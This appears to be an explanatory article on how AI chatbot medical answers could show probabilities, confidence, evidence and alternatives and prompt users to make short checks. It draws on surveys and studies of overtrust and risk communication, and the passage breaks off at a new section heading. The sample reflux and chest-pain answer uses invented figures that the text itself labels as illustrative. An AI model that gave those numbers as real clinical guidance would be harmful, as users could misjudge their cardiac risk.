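# Showing uncertainty and prompting checks in AI medical advice

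## What an AI medical answer tells the user about its own reliability

AI medical advice is the health information that people get by asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, usually with no clinician present. Each chatbot uses a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text so that it can answer questions in plausible prose. People ask about symptoms, medicines, test results and whether to see a doctor. They get a few clear paragraphs within seconds, but some of these are wrong and look much like correct answers.

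One proposed safeguard changes the front end, meaning the wording, layout, links and prompts that the user sees and uses, rather than the model and its filters. Each answer would show how likely each explanation of the symptoms is, how sure the system is, what evidence supports the advice and what else could be wrong. It would also ask the user to make one or two short checks before acting. Whether this would help depends partly on what ordinary answers already convey about their reliability, and partly on what "how sure" means in questions about health.

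### Who asks, and what happens next

About a third of American adults now use chatbots for health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had asked a chatbot about their physical or mental health in the past year. In a second KFF (2026) poll, in May, 29% reported monthly use, up from 17% two years earlier. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 34% ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use one to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Errors are probably most dangerous in that last use, because a wrong answer can keep someone at home who should be in hospital.

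In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and roughly four in ten did not. Not every question needs a doctor, but users who can't easily see one depend on the answer itself for any warning. Among users, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

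Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, which draws on an October 2025 survey, reports that only 18% of people who get health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, while 48% called it highly convenient. Many users still believe they can spot the bad answers. In May, KFF found that 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, as were 69% of those who use AI for health every month.

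### Why fluency is a poor guide

The experimental evidence only partly supports that confidence. People more readily believe statements that are easy to process. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments in which readers judged the same sentences truer in a more legible typeface and found aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed. Chatbot prose is easy to read whether or not the content is right. Jaidka and Cai attribute part of the problem to how developers evaluate models, since standard tests reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty.

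Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay readers can tell when an AI medical answer is inaccurate. They took 150 patients' questions from a website where registered doctors answer the public, generated an AI answer to each, and asked four physicians to grade the AI answers. The physicians graded 44% of them as low accuracy. Across several experiments with 300 lay participants, readers rated these low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' own. When asked whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, readers were right about half the time, and they felt just as confident when they were wrong. The model is several generations old, and current ones err less often, but the readers' misplaced trust is harder to attribute to the model's age.

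Smyth (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations also raised users' confidence in an answer, even when the added length did not make the answer more accurate.

A more recent survey, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), gives a more favourable picture of people's ability to spot bad advice. It showed 115 people 15 short exchanges about common health problems, ten with accurate advice and five with inaccurate advice. Participants trusted the inaccurate advice much less, by about two points on a seven-point scale. Only 11% accepted the bad advice about heartburn as accurate, but 36% accepted the bad advice about a headache with disturbed vision. Tone hardly helped them, because they perceived the chatbot as confident whether its phrasing was firm or tentative. The study was not tightly controlled, since Denecke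 and Gabarron labelled the advice themselves, without a clinician, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. But if the finding about phrasing holds up, adding "may" or "perhaps" to an answer does very little to show users that it is uncertain.

A user who sees one answer also can't tell from it whether another phrasing of the question would have produced a different one. People rephrase a clumsy search query when they see poor results, but a chatbot gives a polished answer even to a clumsy question. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) describes a test of 12 open models on identical medical facts, told either in a clinical voice or in a patient's. The error rate was 36.5% for the clinical version and 46.2% for the patients' versions. These models are much smaller than the ones behind the popular chatbots, so the size of the gap may be different in those chatbots.

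### What "how sure" can mean

Suppose a person has had a burning discomfort in the chest after meals for a week. In a similar sample exchange from Denecke and Gabarron, the chatbot answers that this sounds like acid reflux and advises the user to avoid spicy or fatty food, take an antacid or omeprazole, and see a doctor if the symptoms continue. The answer is sensible. A reader who asks how certain it is could mean any of three different quantities.

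The probability of a condition is how likely a person with particular symptoms is to have it. This does not depend on the chatbot. In an invented example, of 100 people who describe the same symptoms, 85 have reflux, 3 have a heart problem and 12 have something else.

Confidence in the answer is how likely the system's statement is to be correct. If the statement is simply "you have reflux" and the chance of reflux is 85%, confidence in the statement is also 85%, which is probably why people confuse the two. They differ once the answer contains anything else. The probability of a heart problem may be only 3%, for example, but the system can still be almost certain that the user should call an ambulance if the discomfort spreads to the arm or causes breathlessness. A high stated probability can also deserve little confidence. The system may put reflux at 85% based on a single typed line, when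 the user is 64 and has not mentioned that the discomfort also comes on while climbing stairs. Those two facts might halve the figure.

Strength of evidence is the quality of the research behind a medical claim, whoever makes the claim. Good trials support drugs like omeprazole for reflux, but they don't show that a particular user has reflux, so an answer can cite excellent research and still be wrong for that user. A system can also be highly confident about a topic where the evidence is weak. For example, it might correctly give a 95% chance to the statement that nobody has run a decent trial of some herbal tea for heartburn.

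If the whole answer has a single label such as "high confidence", the reader has to guess which of these it refers to. In this case, the dangerous mistake is to read "85% reflux" as "85% safe to stay at home". Whether to stay at home depends mostly on the 3%, and on whether the person has a red flag, a symptom that calls for urgent care whatever the likeliest explanation. A number can also be clear about what it measures but poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence doesn't match the share of answers that prove right. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) reports a case where greater stated confidence went with fewer correct answers.

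### Chance and missing knowledge

Two answers can give the same percentage for different reasons. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from chance that no one can remove, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a fair coin, where no further information will improve on a 50% forecast of heads. *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) gives the spread of a cancer and the flare-ups of multiple sclerosis as medical examples of chance. In the burning chest example, nobody can tell the user for certain whether the discomfort will be gone in two weeks.

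Two sources of epistemic uncertainty matter to a user because they call for different actions. The model may lack facts about the patient, such as the discomfort on the stairs, which the user already knows and only needs to supply. Or it may lack medical knowledge, for instance about a drug warning issued after its training ended. More detail from the user will not fill that gap, so the user needs another source, such as a pharmacist or the current leaflet.

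Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, turn the distinction into rules for clinicians' software. Three of them carry over to the chest case fairly directly:

- If epistemic uncertainty is above a set threshold and the system can identify missing inputs, it should ask for them. Here that means asking about age, exertion and other medicines.
- If aleatoric uncertainty is above its threshold, nothing is missing and the reasons behind the prediction are stable, the system should accept the uncertainty and discourage further tests. A user in that position gains nothing by asking the chatbot again. What helps is a plan: how long to wait, and what change would mean seeing someone sooner.
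- If uncertainty multiplied by clinical risk exceeds a safety threshold, the system should hand the decision to a human. A small doubt about a heart problem can pass that threshold when a large doubt about indigestion does not.

Zikos and colleagues offer this as a blueprint and have not tested it on patients. They group gaps in medical knowledge with biological variability, as things beyond anyone's control. Strictly speaking, those gaps are epistemic uncertainty, even when the whole profession shares them. But their grouping seems more useful for someone deciding what to do tonight, because nothing that person can look up or measure will close a gap in medical science.

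A percentage alone doesn't show how much information about the user it is based on. An AI might say "70% likely" after a full history or after one typed sentence, but only the user who typed one sentence can add useful information straight away.

### Trust, reliance and the disclaimer

Jaidka and Cai define trust in a chatbot as a willingness to act on its output without checking it independently. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. The two often differ. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. So asking people in an experiment only how much they trust an answer may not show what they would do with it. Measuring the model's accuracy can't show this either. In an Oxford trial of 1,298 people, chatbots alone identified conditions far better than people using them did.

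Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong. Jaidka and Cai mention a patient who spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's dietary suggestion. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, Tanatarova (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment for a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) and that he nearly died as a result.

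Under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, gets less attention, but a person who dismisses correct advice to go to hospital is in as much danger as one who believes false reassurance. The distrust behind under-reliance was common in Denecke and Gabarron's study, where 30% of participants disagreed that one piece of accurate advice about a feverish child was accurate.

A warning that made people doubt every answer would eliminate over-reliance, but people would then under-rely on every correct answer. A useful warning has to reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than it reduces acceptance of right ones. A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor", is poorly suited to this because it does not vary with how sure the system is. If it appears on every answer, it cannot help users identify the wrong ones.

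In any case disclaimers have become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 real patients' questions to models from successive years. They looked for explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional, and did not count the familiar suggestion to consult a physician. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure rests on a single model, and the researchers used programming interfaces rather than the consumer apps, so ordinary users may have seen a different rate. The direction is hard to dispute. (Figures from other studies may not be comparable: *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* puts disclaimers and referrals on a single five-point scale.)

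Sharma and colleagues found that models attached disclaimers more often to high-risk medical images than to low-risk ones. This pattern reflects how serious the illness might be, but doesn't show how likely the reading was to be wrong. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) tested for a link between disclaimers and harm in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*. They entered ten descriptions of eye emergencies five times each and judged 38% of DeepSeek R1's answers potentially harmful. Across the ten cases, the share of its answers with a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with the share that could do harm.

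### The design and the views about it

The design under study replaces the general notice with information specific to the answer. It has five parts, and for the person with the burning chest they might come out like this:

- Probability: reflux is the likeliest cause, and a heart problem is unlikely but possible.
- Confidence: the estimate rests on one sentence from the user and could change a good deal with more facts.
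- Evidence: trials support the suggested drug for reflux, with a link to a summary of them.
- Alternatives: an ulcer, gallstones or angina could feel similar. Clinicians call the full list a differential diagnosis.
- Checks: does the discomfort ever come on with exertion, and does the drug's label warn against any medicine the user already takes?

The confidence line is an uncertainty mark, which is any phrase, number, band or highlight in an answer that shows how sure the system is. The two questions at the end form a verification routine, a short, fixed set of checks to make before acting. A careful user can already get some of this by asking. Naheed Ali, a Florida physician whom Tanatarova interviewed, recommends asking a chatbot for a range of possible causes, the warning signs that call for medical care, and its sources. The design would give the same information to people who don't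 think to ask for it.

There are roughly three views on whether an AI medical answer should tell users how reliable it is. Some people, including Jaidka and Cai, want to help users judge the answer for themselves. They argue that people misplace their trust because the interface strongly encourages belief but gives them little help with checking, and that designers can fix this. Others would protect users through better models, filters and human review. They can cite *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), which found that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI for healthcare tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and that people generally wanted humans to review what it does. A third group wants the chatbot to answer plainly, because they think a worried person needs one clear instruction about what to do next, and that percentages, alternatives and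 suggestions to check the answer will mostly obscure it.

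## The case for giving users the means to judge the answer

The case for helping users judge an answer rests on four claims: chatbots will continue to make some mistakes, no clinician reads the answer before the user acts on it, only the user knows the facts that the question left out, and the user lives with the result. If these claims are true, the user is often the last person who could catch a dangerous error, and designers should provide the means to do so.

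### Why the reader has to be part of the safeguard

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot chatbot in Microsoft's web browser. They concluded that designers should stop trying to make users trust the system and ask instead "how do we help users recognise when this system is wrong?" They think that error is built into language models and that no amount of engineering will remove it. Their interviews can't establish that, but the case for helping users recognise errors doesn't depend on it. A model that got one medical answer in a hundred wrong would still give 10,000 wrong answers for every million questions.

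In a hospital, a doctor who sees a doubtful AI diagnosis has usually examined the patient and can overrule it. At home, only the user can do the checking, and users don't do it well unaided. *What's the Difference?* (2026) studied people diagnosing themselves with an AI's help and found that the direction of the AI's recommendation, not its accuracy, drove their decisions. The paper recommends a design close to the one discussed here: matching the stated confidence to the reliability of the recommendation, offering alternative diagnoses instead of one verdict, and asking users why their first guess might be wrong. A sceptic could conclude instead that, if people follow whatever the AI tells them, the main need is for more accurate recommendations.

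Better models also can't supply facts that the user hasn't typed in. *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education*, which assesses chatbots' dietary advice for people with braces, notes that a chatbot doesn't automatically have a patient's age, habits or stage of treatment, so a generally reasonable answer may be incomplete for that patient. In the chest case from the previous section, only the user knows that the discomfort also comes on while climbing stairs. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) argues that a system's confidence should change as it receives such facts, and that the system should ask for more information while its confidence is low and give a diagnosis only when its confidence is high.

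As for who bears the result, two people with the same 3% chance of a heart problem may reasonably choose differently if one of them lives alone, an hour from the nearest hospital. A chatbot that gives only a verdict has made that choice for both of them. (Whether users want the job of judging is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

Jaidka and Cai argue for starting with the interface rather than with lessons for users. People sensibly trust medicines and aeroplanes that they can't inspect, because regulators, licences and audits stand behind them. With a chatbot, the cues people rely on come from the same system that wrote the answer, so they give no independent information about whether it is right. Jaidka and Cai divide the remedies into two kinds. Source citations and uncertainty cues enable users to evaluate an answer. Cooling-off periods and prompts within the conversation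 get them to do it, which matters because users differ in their motivation to check as well as in their ability. The five-part design uses both kinds. Its uncertainty marks, evidence and alternatives make checking possible, and its verification routine is meant to get users to check.

### Words, numbers or bands for confidence

A chatbot can express its confidence as a phrase ("probably"), a number (85%) or a band (low, moderate, high). In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed eight regular AI users mock-ups of all three in a chat about a medicine's side effects. Most preferred percentages, which seemed more exact, and one said that "high confidence" would not be enough for a question about health. Several planned to use the confidence shown to decide how much checking to do. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) described highlighted words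 as an "attention guide" to what needed verifying.

People who liked the percentages did not agree on what the figures meant. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took the figure as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the cited source, and several moved between these readings within one interview. One woman thought that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so a figure meant to guide her checking would have led her to skip it. Interviews with eight people, none older than 29, can't show how common each misreading is, but they do show which ones designers need to prevent.

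A confidence band such as "moderate" is less exact than a percentage, which may be an advantage. A system that can't reliably tell 70% from 80% may still be able to separate shaky answers from solid ones, and a band implies no more precision than that. A later section covers how well current models can do either. Whatever the format, Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted to know where the figure came from. "Moderate confidence that this is reflux, because the estimate uses one sentence from you" names the claim, gives the reason for the rating, and hints that more detail from the user would help.

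Designers of software for clinicians have worked on the same problem for longer. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers and extracted 12 design patterns, or reusable solutions to recurring problems. In one, Confidence-Enhanced Prediction, the interface shows each prediction beside the system's confidence in it. An obstetrician told them that this matched ordinary practice, since colleagues who give an opinion also say how sure they are. Other patterns compare a patient's results with normal ranges or with similar patients, and the review also lists published research as something clinicians want to see next to an AI's output. But Sheng and colleagues left out systems for patients because these have very different aims. Two of their 12 health professionals also warned that one of the more technical charts would confuse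 people who know little about AI. The patterns are useful ideas for a consumer chatbot, but weak evidence that any of them would work there.

Under the CURE-AI framework, the same uncertainty figure can justify different actions. For example, Zikos and colleagues write that when a system reports 20% uncertainty, this can justify exploratory tests at the start of an illness but only follow-up monitoring at discharge.

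The framework has two further rules. First, when the AI's recommendation conflicts with a mandatory hospital protocol, the system follows the protocol unless doing so looks dangerous for this patient, in which case it alerts a clinician. For someone at home, the closest equivalent to a protocol is probably an instruction from their own doctor. If a chatbot's advice conflicts with that instruction, the chatbot should send the user back to the doctor rather than quietly replace the instruction. Second, when a forecast is based on too short a record, the system should wait and measure again. Similarly, a user with a week of mild burning after meals and no warning signs could record when it happens over a few days.

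Zikos and colleagues contrast two outputs for a patient with high blood sugar. A standard model recommends starting long-acting insulin. Their version calls high blood sugar probable but withholds treatment advice until someone uploads the missing readings from the patient's glucose monitor. The second output is clearly safer, but it includes the phrase "high epistemic uncertainty", which a chatbot for the public would have to put in plainer words.

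Zikos and colleagues also propose a partial answer to the worry that the same system produces both the error and the uncertainty mark. A separate set of fixed rules, outside the language model, would compare the measured uncertainty with thresholds. Templates filled from those measurements would keep the text from sounding surer than the measurements warrant, but they can't help if the measurements are wrong. The framework's equations are conceptual and not meant for computation. Zikos and colleagues say the mapping from uncertainty to action would need revision if clinicians using such a system did not order fewer inappropriate tests or break fewer protocols.

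### Probabilities as numbers of people

There is much more research on showing the probability of a condition, mostly in leaflets and decision aids, which are documents that help patients compare treatments.

Words convey probabilities poorly. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review of 33 studies, found that lay people's average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and of "common" from 34% to 71%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people on statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34.2% on average, while those given the equivalent number put it at 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. If people interpret diagnoses the same way, a user with heartburn who reads in a chatbot's answer that a heart problem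 is "rare" may think the chance is nearly one in five. Most of this evidence concerns side effects, though, and a worried person may interpret words about a diagnosis differently.

Numbers reduce misunderstanding but don't eliminate it. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of ten studies, found that words led to overestimates at every level of frequency. Even among participants who saw the number, only 9% to 50% gave the correct probability afterwards. There is some support for using both, and in 10 of the 12 samples in the review of verbal probabilities, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words. When both are used, *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, recommends putting the number first because people's interpretations then vary less.

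The usual advice is to go one step further and write "3 in 100 people" instead of "3%". It goes back largely to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that people find such figures easier because humans and other animals have learned about risks by counting cases for most of their evolution, as *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* recounts. The advantage is easiest to see with a test result. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, that the test detects 90% of those who have it, and that it is also positive in 10% of those who don't. What is the chance that someone with a positive result is ill? In percentages this takes a formula:

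0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%

The calculation takes little more than counting when it uses numbers of people. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who are well, 99 also test positive. So 108 people test positive and 9 of them are ill, which is again about 8%.

The evidence is good for problems like this one. *Risk literacy assessment of general practitioners and medical students* cites a fairly large pooled effect of 0.69 standard deviations. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial, supported the format for a single test result but found that odds worked better for several tests in a row.

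But "3 in 100 people like you have a heart problem" is much simpler than the test example because it gives a single probability. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reserve the term "natural frequencies" for sets of linked counts like those in the test example, partly because mixing the two kinds of statement makes the evidence look contradictory. For single probabilities, they found that no format was clearly better. One high-credibility result favoured percentages over rates per 1,000, another study found no difference, and two more gave opposite results. The popular claim that people understand "3 in 100" better than "3%" therefore goes beyond the evidence.

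Other details of the wording seem to matter more. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues (2021), in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, reviewed the research for an international body that sets standards for decision aids. They accept either format as long as the sentence names the group and the period it applies to. Their example of what goes wrong is a doctor who tells a patient starting fluoxetine, an antidepressant, that there is a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The patient may conclude that 30% of her own sexual encounters will go badly, when the doctor meant 30% of the people who take the drug. They also advise writers to:

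- use the same denominator throughout, so that readers compare 3 in 100 with 12 in 100 and not with 1 in 8;
- prefer small denominators such as 100 to large ones such as 10,000;
- avoid the "1 in X" form, which makes a risk seem bigger.

The last two can conflict. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* found that 61–65% of patients understood frequencies with small denominators, such as 1 in 5, compared with 36% for large ones. "20 in 100" is a reasonable compromise, but more than a third of the patients did not understand even the easier format.

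*Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) later compared 35 of these recommendations with 1,119 findings from 316 papers. It found strong support for using consistent denominators and icon arrays (grids of small figures, some coloured in), and for avoiding verbal terms and "1 in X". No finding contradicted a recommendation, but several recommendations had thin support, and research on communicating uncertainty was still inadequate. The evidence behind the proposed design is therefore uneven. Designers know a fair amount about how to show that 3 people in 100 have a heart problem, but much less about how to show that the true number might be 10.

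The phrase "people like you" is a harder problem because it doesn't specify how those people resemble the user. A figure for everyone with a burning chest after meals is different from a figure for 64-year-old smokers with the same complaint, and there may be no study of either group. A chatbot can always produce a number, but if no study supports it, the precise format makes a guess look like a statistic. An honest answer therefore has to name the group and make clear when the figure is only a rough estimate.

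Some users may also be better off without the numbers. Bonner and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 19% of adults in 23 countries can do no more than count, sort and do basic arithmetic. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 Dutch decision aids, of which 160 used numbers. Developers had created only four with patients who had limited health literacy, and those four described the risks only in words or left them out. Bonner and colleagues think patients should always be able to get the numbers but are unsure whether the numbers should come first. A chatbot can put the instruction first, in plain words, and the figures below it.

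### Evidence tied to a claim

Most chatbots that cite sources put links in or under the answer. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted each claim to come with a short excerpt from the source supporting it, which they could open without leaving the chat. These excerpts would save them effort and help expose invented sources, a concern because some had followed links to websites that did not exist.

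An excerpt would also help with a problem that Seymour and colleagues observed. Their participants found Copilot's answers more trustworthy because of the citations but mostly felt no need to open them, and spurious footnotes looked as plausible as errors in the main text. A user who sees the relevant sentence might notice that it is about something else. Seymour and colleagues also suggest a button that runs the question through an ordinary search engine, because people already check answers that way and one click takes little effort. But their participants often consulted the same sources as the chatbot, so this check would not always be independent.

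A chatbot can't usefully include an excerpt for every sentence. Excerpts matter most for claims the user is about to act on, such as a recommendation to take a drug. Some decision aids also rate the strength of the evidence with stars or with labels like "high" and "low", but Bonner and colleagues found very little research on how these ratings affect decisions.

### Alternatives that would change the action

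A long list of possible diseases is hard to use, even though it is easy to generate. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (Réa-Neto and Vieira, 2026) advises intensive-care doctors to keep a ranked set of hypotheses, each with its probability, mechanism, the consequences of missing it and the tests that could change the treatment. It suggests asking, for example, which diagnosis the doctor must not miss and which finding contradicts the leading hypothesis.

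In a simpler version of the idea for someone at home, the answer names an alternative separately only if it would change what the person does next. In the chest case, a stomach ulcer and gallstones both call for a doctor's appointment if the trouble continues, so the answer can group them in one line. Angina, chest discomfort from a poor blood supply to the heart, calls for phoning a doctor today or getting an ambulance, so it needs its own line even though it is the least likely of the three. This rule keeps the list short and means that what the user reads first doesn't depend on the order of probability.

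### A routine of one to three checks

The routine has at most three steps, each meant to catch a different kind of failure. Asking about red flags catches an answer that is reasonable for most people but dangerous for this user. Asking what facts were left out gives the system or the user the detail that could change the estimate. Checking one independent source, such as a medicine's leaflet or a pharmacist, catches errors in the system's medical information.

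Réa-Neto and Vieira propose something similar for doctors, a "cognitive pause" at critical moments in a patient's care. The doctor asks whether the diagnosis still explains the course of the illness, whether any new evidence contradicts it, and whether there is a high-risk alternative to rule out now. They acknowledge that no controlled trial has shown that such pauses improve diagnosis. For patients, *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* calls on developers to build interfaces that encourage people to verify what they read and link them to reputable sources. Its sample prompt, "Consult your doctor about this information", is so general that it would work much like a disclaimer. A specific question such as "Does it come on when you climb stairs?" takes five seconds to answer, and the answer could change what the user does that evening.

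The list has only three steps, partly because users probably wouldn't read a longer one. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, which assessed chatbots on a hormone disorder, recommends presenting one actionable idea at a time. Not every answer needs all three steps. If a user asks whether to take a vitamin tablet with food, the leaflet might be enough.

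### The same answer, arranged well and badly

Here is a complete answer for the person who reports a week of burning chest discomfort after meals. Its medical numbers are illustrative, and nobody should use them to make a decision.

> **Call an ambulance now if** you have chest discomfort that spreads to your arm, neck, jaw or back, or that comes with breathlessness, sweating, faintness or vomiting. Don't wait to see whether an antacid helps.
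>
> **If not, does the discomfort ever come on when you climb stairs, hurry or carry something heavy?** If it does, contact a doctor today, even if it stops when you rest. The rest of this answer assumes that it doesn't.
>
> **The most likely cause is acid reflux.** Of 100 adults who describe a week of burning in the chest after meals, roughly:
>
> - 85 have reflux
> - 12 have something else in the gullet, stomach or gallbladder, such as an ulcer or gallstones
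> - 3 have a heart problem
>
> **I am moderately sure of this.** The estimate uses one sentence from you. If you are over 60, smoke, or have diabetes or high blood pressure, the number with a heart problem could be 10 or more, and you should speak to a doctor this week.
>
> **For reflux,** avoid spicy and fatty food, and try an antacid or omeprazole. See a doctor if you are no better in two weeks, or sooner if you have trouble swallowing or lose weight without trying. Get urgent help if you vomit blood or pass black stools.
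>
> **Trials have found that omeprazole relieves reflux better than a dummy pill.** (Open to read the key sentence, its source and its date.) This doesn't show that you have reflux.
>
> **Before you take omeprazole,** check the leaflet's section on other medicines for any you take, or ask a pharmacist.

The answer contains all three checks, and the first two come before the diagnosis because they determine whether the diagnosis matters. Someone who stops reading after two paragraphs has already seen the part that could save their life. "Moderately" refers to the estimate, and the sentences after it explain what would change that estimate. The answer is about 260 words, which is long for a phone screen, so a designer might reasonably hide the evidence until the user asks for it.

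The next version has nearly the same content:

> You most likely have acid reflux (85%, high confidence, strong evidence). Trials show that omeprazole relieves reflux better than a dummy pill, and antacids and avoiding spicy or fatty food can also help. Check your other medicines for interactions. Other possible causes include ulcers, gallstones and other problems of the gullet, stomach or gallbladder (around 1 in 8) and, rarely, heart problems (1 in 33). Age, smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure and discomfort on exertion may affect these estimates. See a doctor if symptoms last more than two weeks or you have trouble swallowing, weight loss, black stools, vomiting of blood, breathlessness, sweating, faintness, or pain spreading to the arm, neck, jaw or back. Some of these may need urgent care. AI can make mistakes, so please verify important information.

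The answer contains most of the facts, and it would pass a checklist that covered only whether it mentioned uncertainty, alternatives, evidence and red flags. But the first sentence puts three different quantities in one bracket, and a reader could take "85%, high confidence, strong evidence" as permission to stay at home. The three groups now have three different formats, and "rarely" appears next to a "1 in X" figure, though researchers advise against both forms. The most important fact, discomfort on exertion, is now one of several things that "may affect these estimates", so the user isn't asked about it. The signs of a heart attack come after weight loss in a list that starts with a two-week wait. The last sentence is a request for verification that doesn't specify what to verify.

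The order of the better version has some support. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, which assessed chatbot information about shingles, recommends giving a short explanation and the key safety actions first, then detail and sources. It did not test whether this order works better.

### How many errors would remain

Supporters of the design can state what they expect from it as a formula:

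**errors remaining = E × (1 − s × c × d)**

E is the number of wrong answers that reach users. Of these, s is the share that the system marks as doubtful, c is the chance that the user checks a marked answer, and d is the chance that a check reveals the error.

Suppose there are 10 errors (E = 10) and the system marks 8 of them (s = 0.8). If users check 30% of the marked errors (c = 0.3) and a check reveals the error 75% of the time (d = 0.75), they check 2.4 errors and find 1.8. That leaves 8.2 errors, even though the system marked most of them and most checks worked. If users instead check 90% of the marked errors (c = 0.9), they check 7.2 and find 5.4, which leaves 4.6.

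| Case | s | c | d | Errors remaining out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 8.2 |
| Perfect marking | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 7.75 |
| Perfect checks | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Most users check | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 4.6 |
| Every user checks | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 4.0 |

Because the three quantities multiply, the smallest one limits the gain from improving the other two. From the starting point, even perfect marking removes less than half an additional error, while getting most users to check removes 3.6. This is the reason for the verification routine and for Jaidka and Cai's insistence that cues alone are not enough. The values here are invented, and later sections cover what researchers have measured for each quantity.

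The formula makes several assumptions, and some of them flatter the design:

- Users never check unmarked answers.
- A user who discovers an error then does the right thing. In practice someone might learn that the answer was wrong and still not know what to do.
- Marks and checks create no new errors. A user who rejects a correct answer because of a mark doesn't appear in the total.
- Every error counts the same, so poor advice about spicy food weighs as much as a missed heart attack.
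- The values of c and d apply to the same people and the same errors. If the users who check are mostly those who would have spotted the error anyway, figures from separate studies will overstate the benefit.

The assumption about unmarked answers matters because people already check some answers. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly, nearly 95% reported verifying answers at least some of the time. Suppose that, before any marks appeared, a user checked 30% of all answers at random. With the same d of 0.75, 7.75 errors would remain, slightly fewer than the 8.2 that remain with marks, because the user now treats unmarked answers as safe. If users stop checking unmarked answers, marks help only when s × c is larger than the share of answers users would have checked anyway. With s at 0.8, that product is 0.24 when c is 0.3 and 0.72 when c is 0.9.

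The formula leaves out false alarms, which also matter. Suppose the 10 errors are among 100 answers, and the system also marks 27 of the 90 correct ones. Only 8 of the 35 marked answers are then wrong. Someone who checks several marked answers and finds no errors may well stop checking, which would lower c.

Supporters reply that a red-flag question doesn't need a mark. If the chatbot asks it after every description of chest pain, s is effectively 1 for the errors that such a question can catch, however badly the system judges its own confidence. They also point out that nobody has to rely on this layer alone. Jaidka and Cai borrow the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which every safeguard has holes but a second safeguard covers some of the holes in the first. Better models and filters reduce E, and users' checks then remove some of the remaining errors. If a better model halved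 E to 5, the other starting values would leave 4.1 errors, or 2.3 if most users checked.

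## The case for other safeguards and for plainer answers

The errors-remaining formula can also support an argument against the design. With its starting values, marks and checks remove 1.8 errors in 10, while halving the model's mistakes removes 5 and requires nothing of the user. Some critics want developers and regulators to deal with errors before an answer reaches anyone. Others think good models now make so few errors that marks and checks would lead people to reject more good advice than bad.

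### Stopping errors before the user sees them

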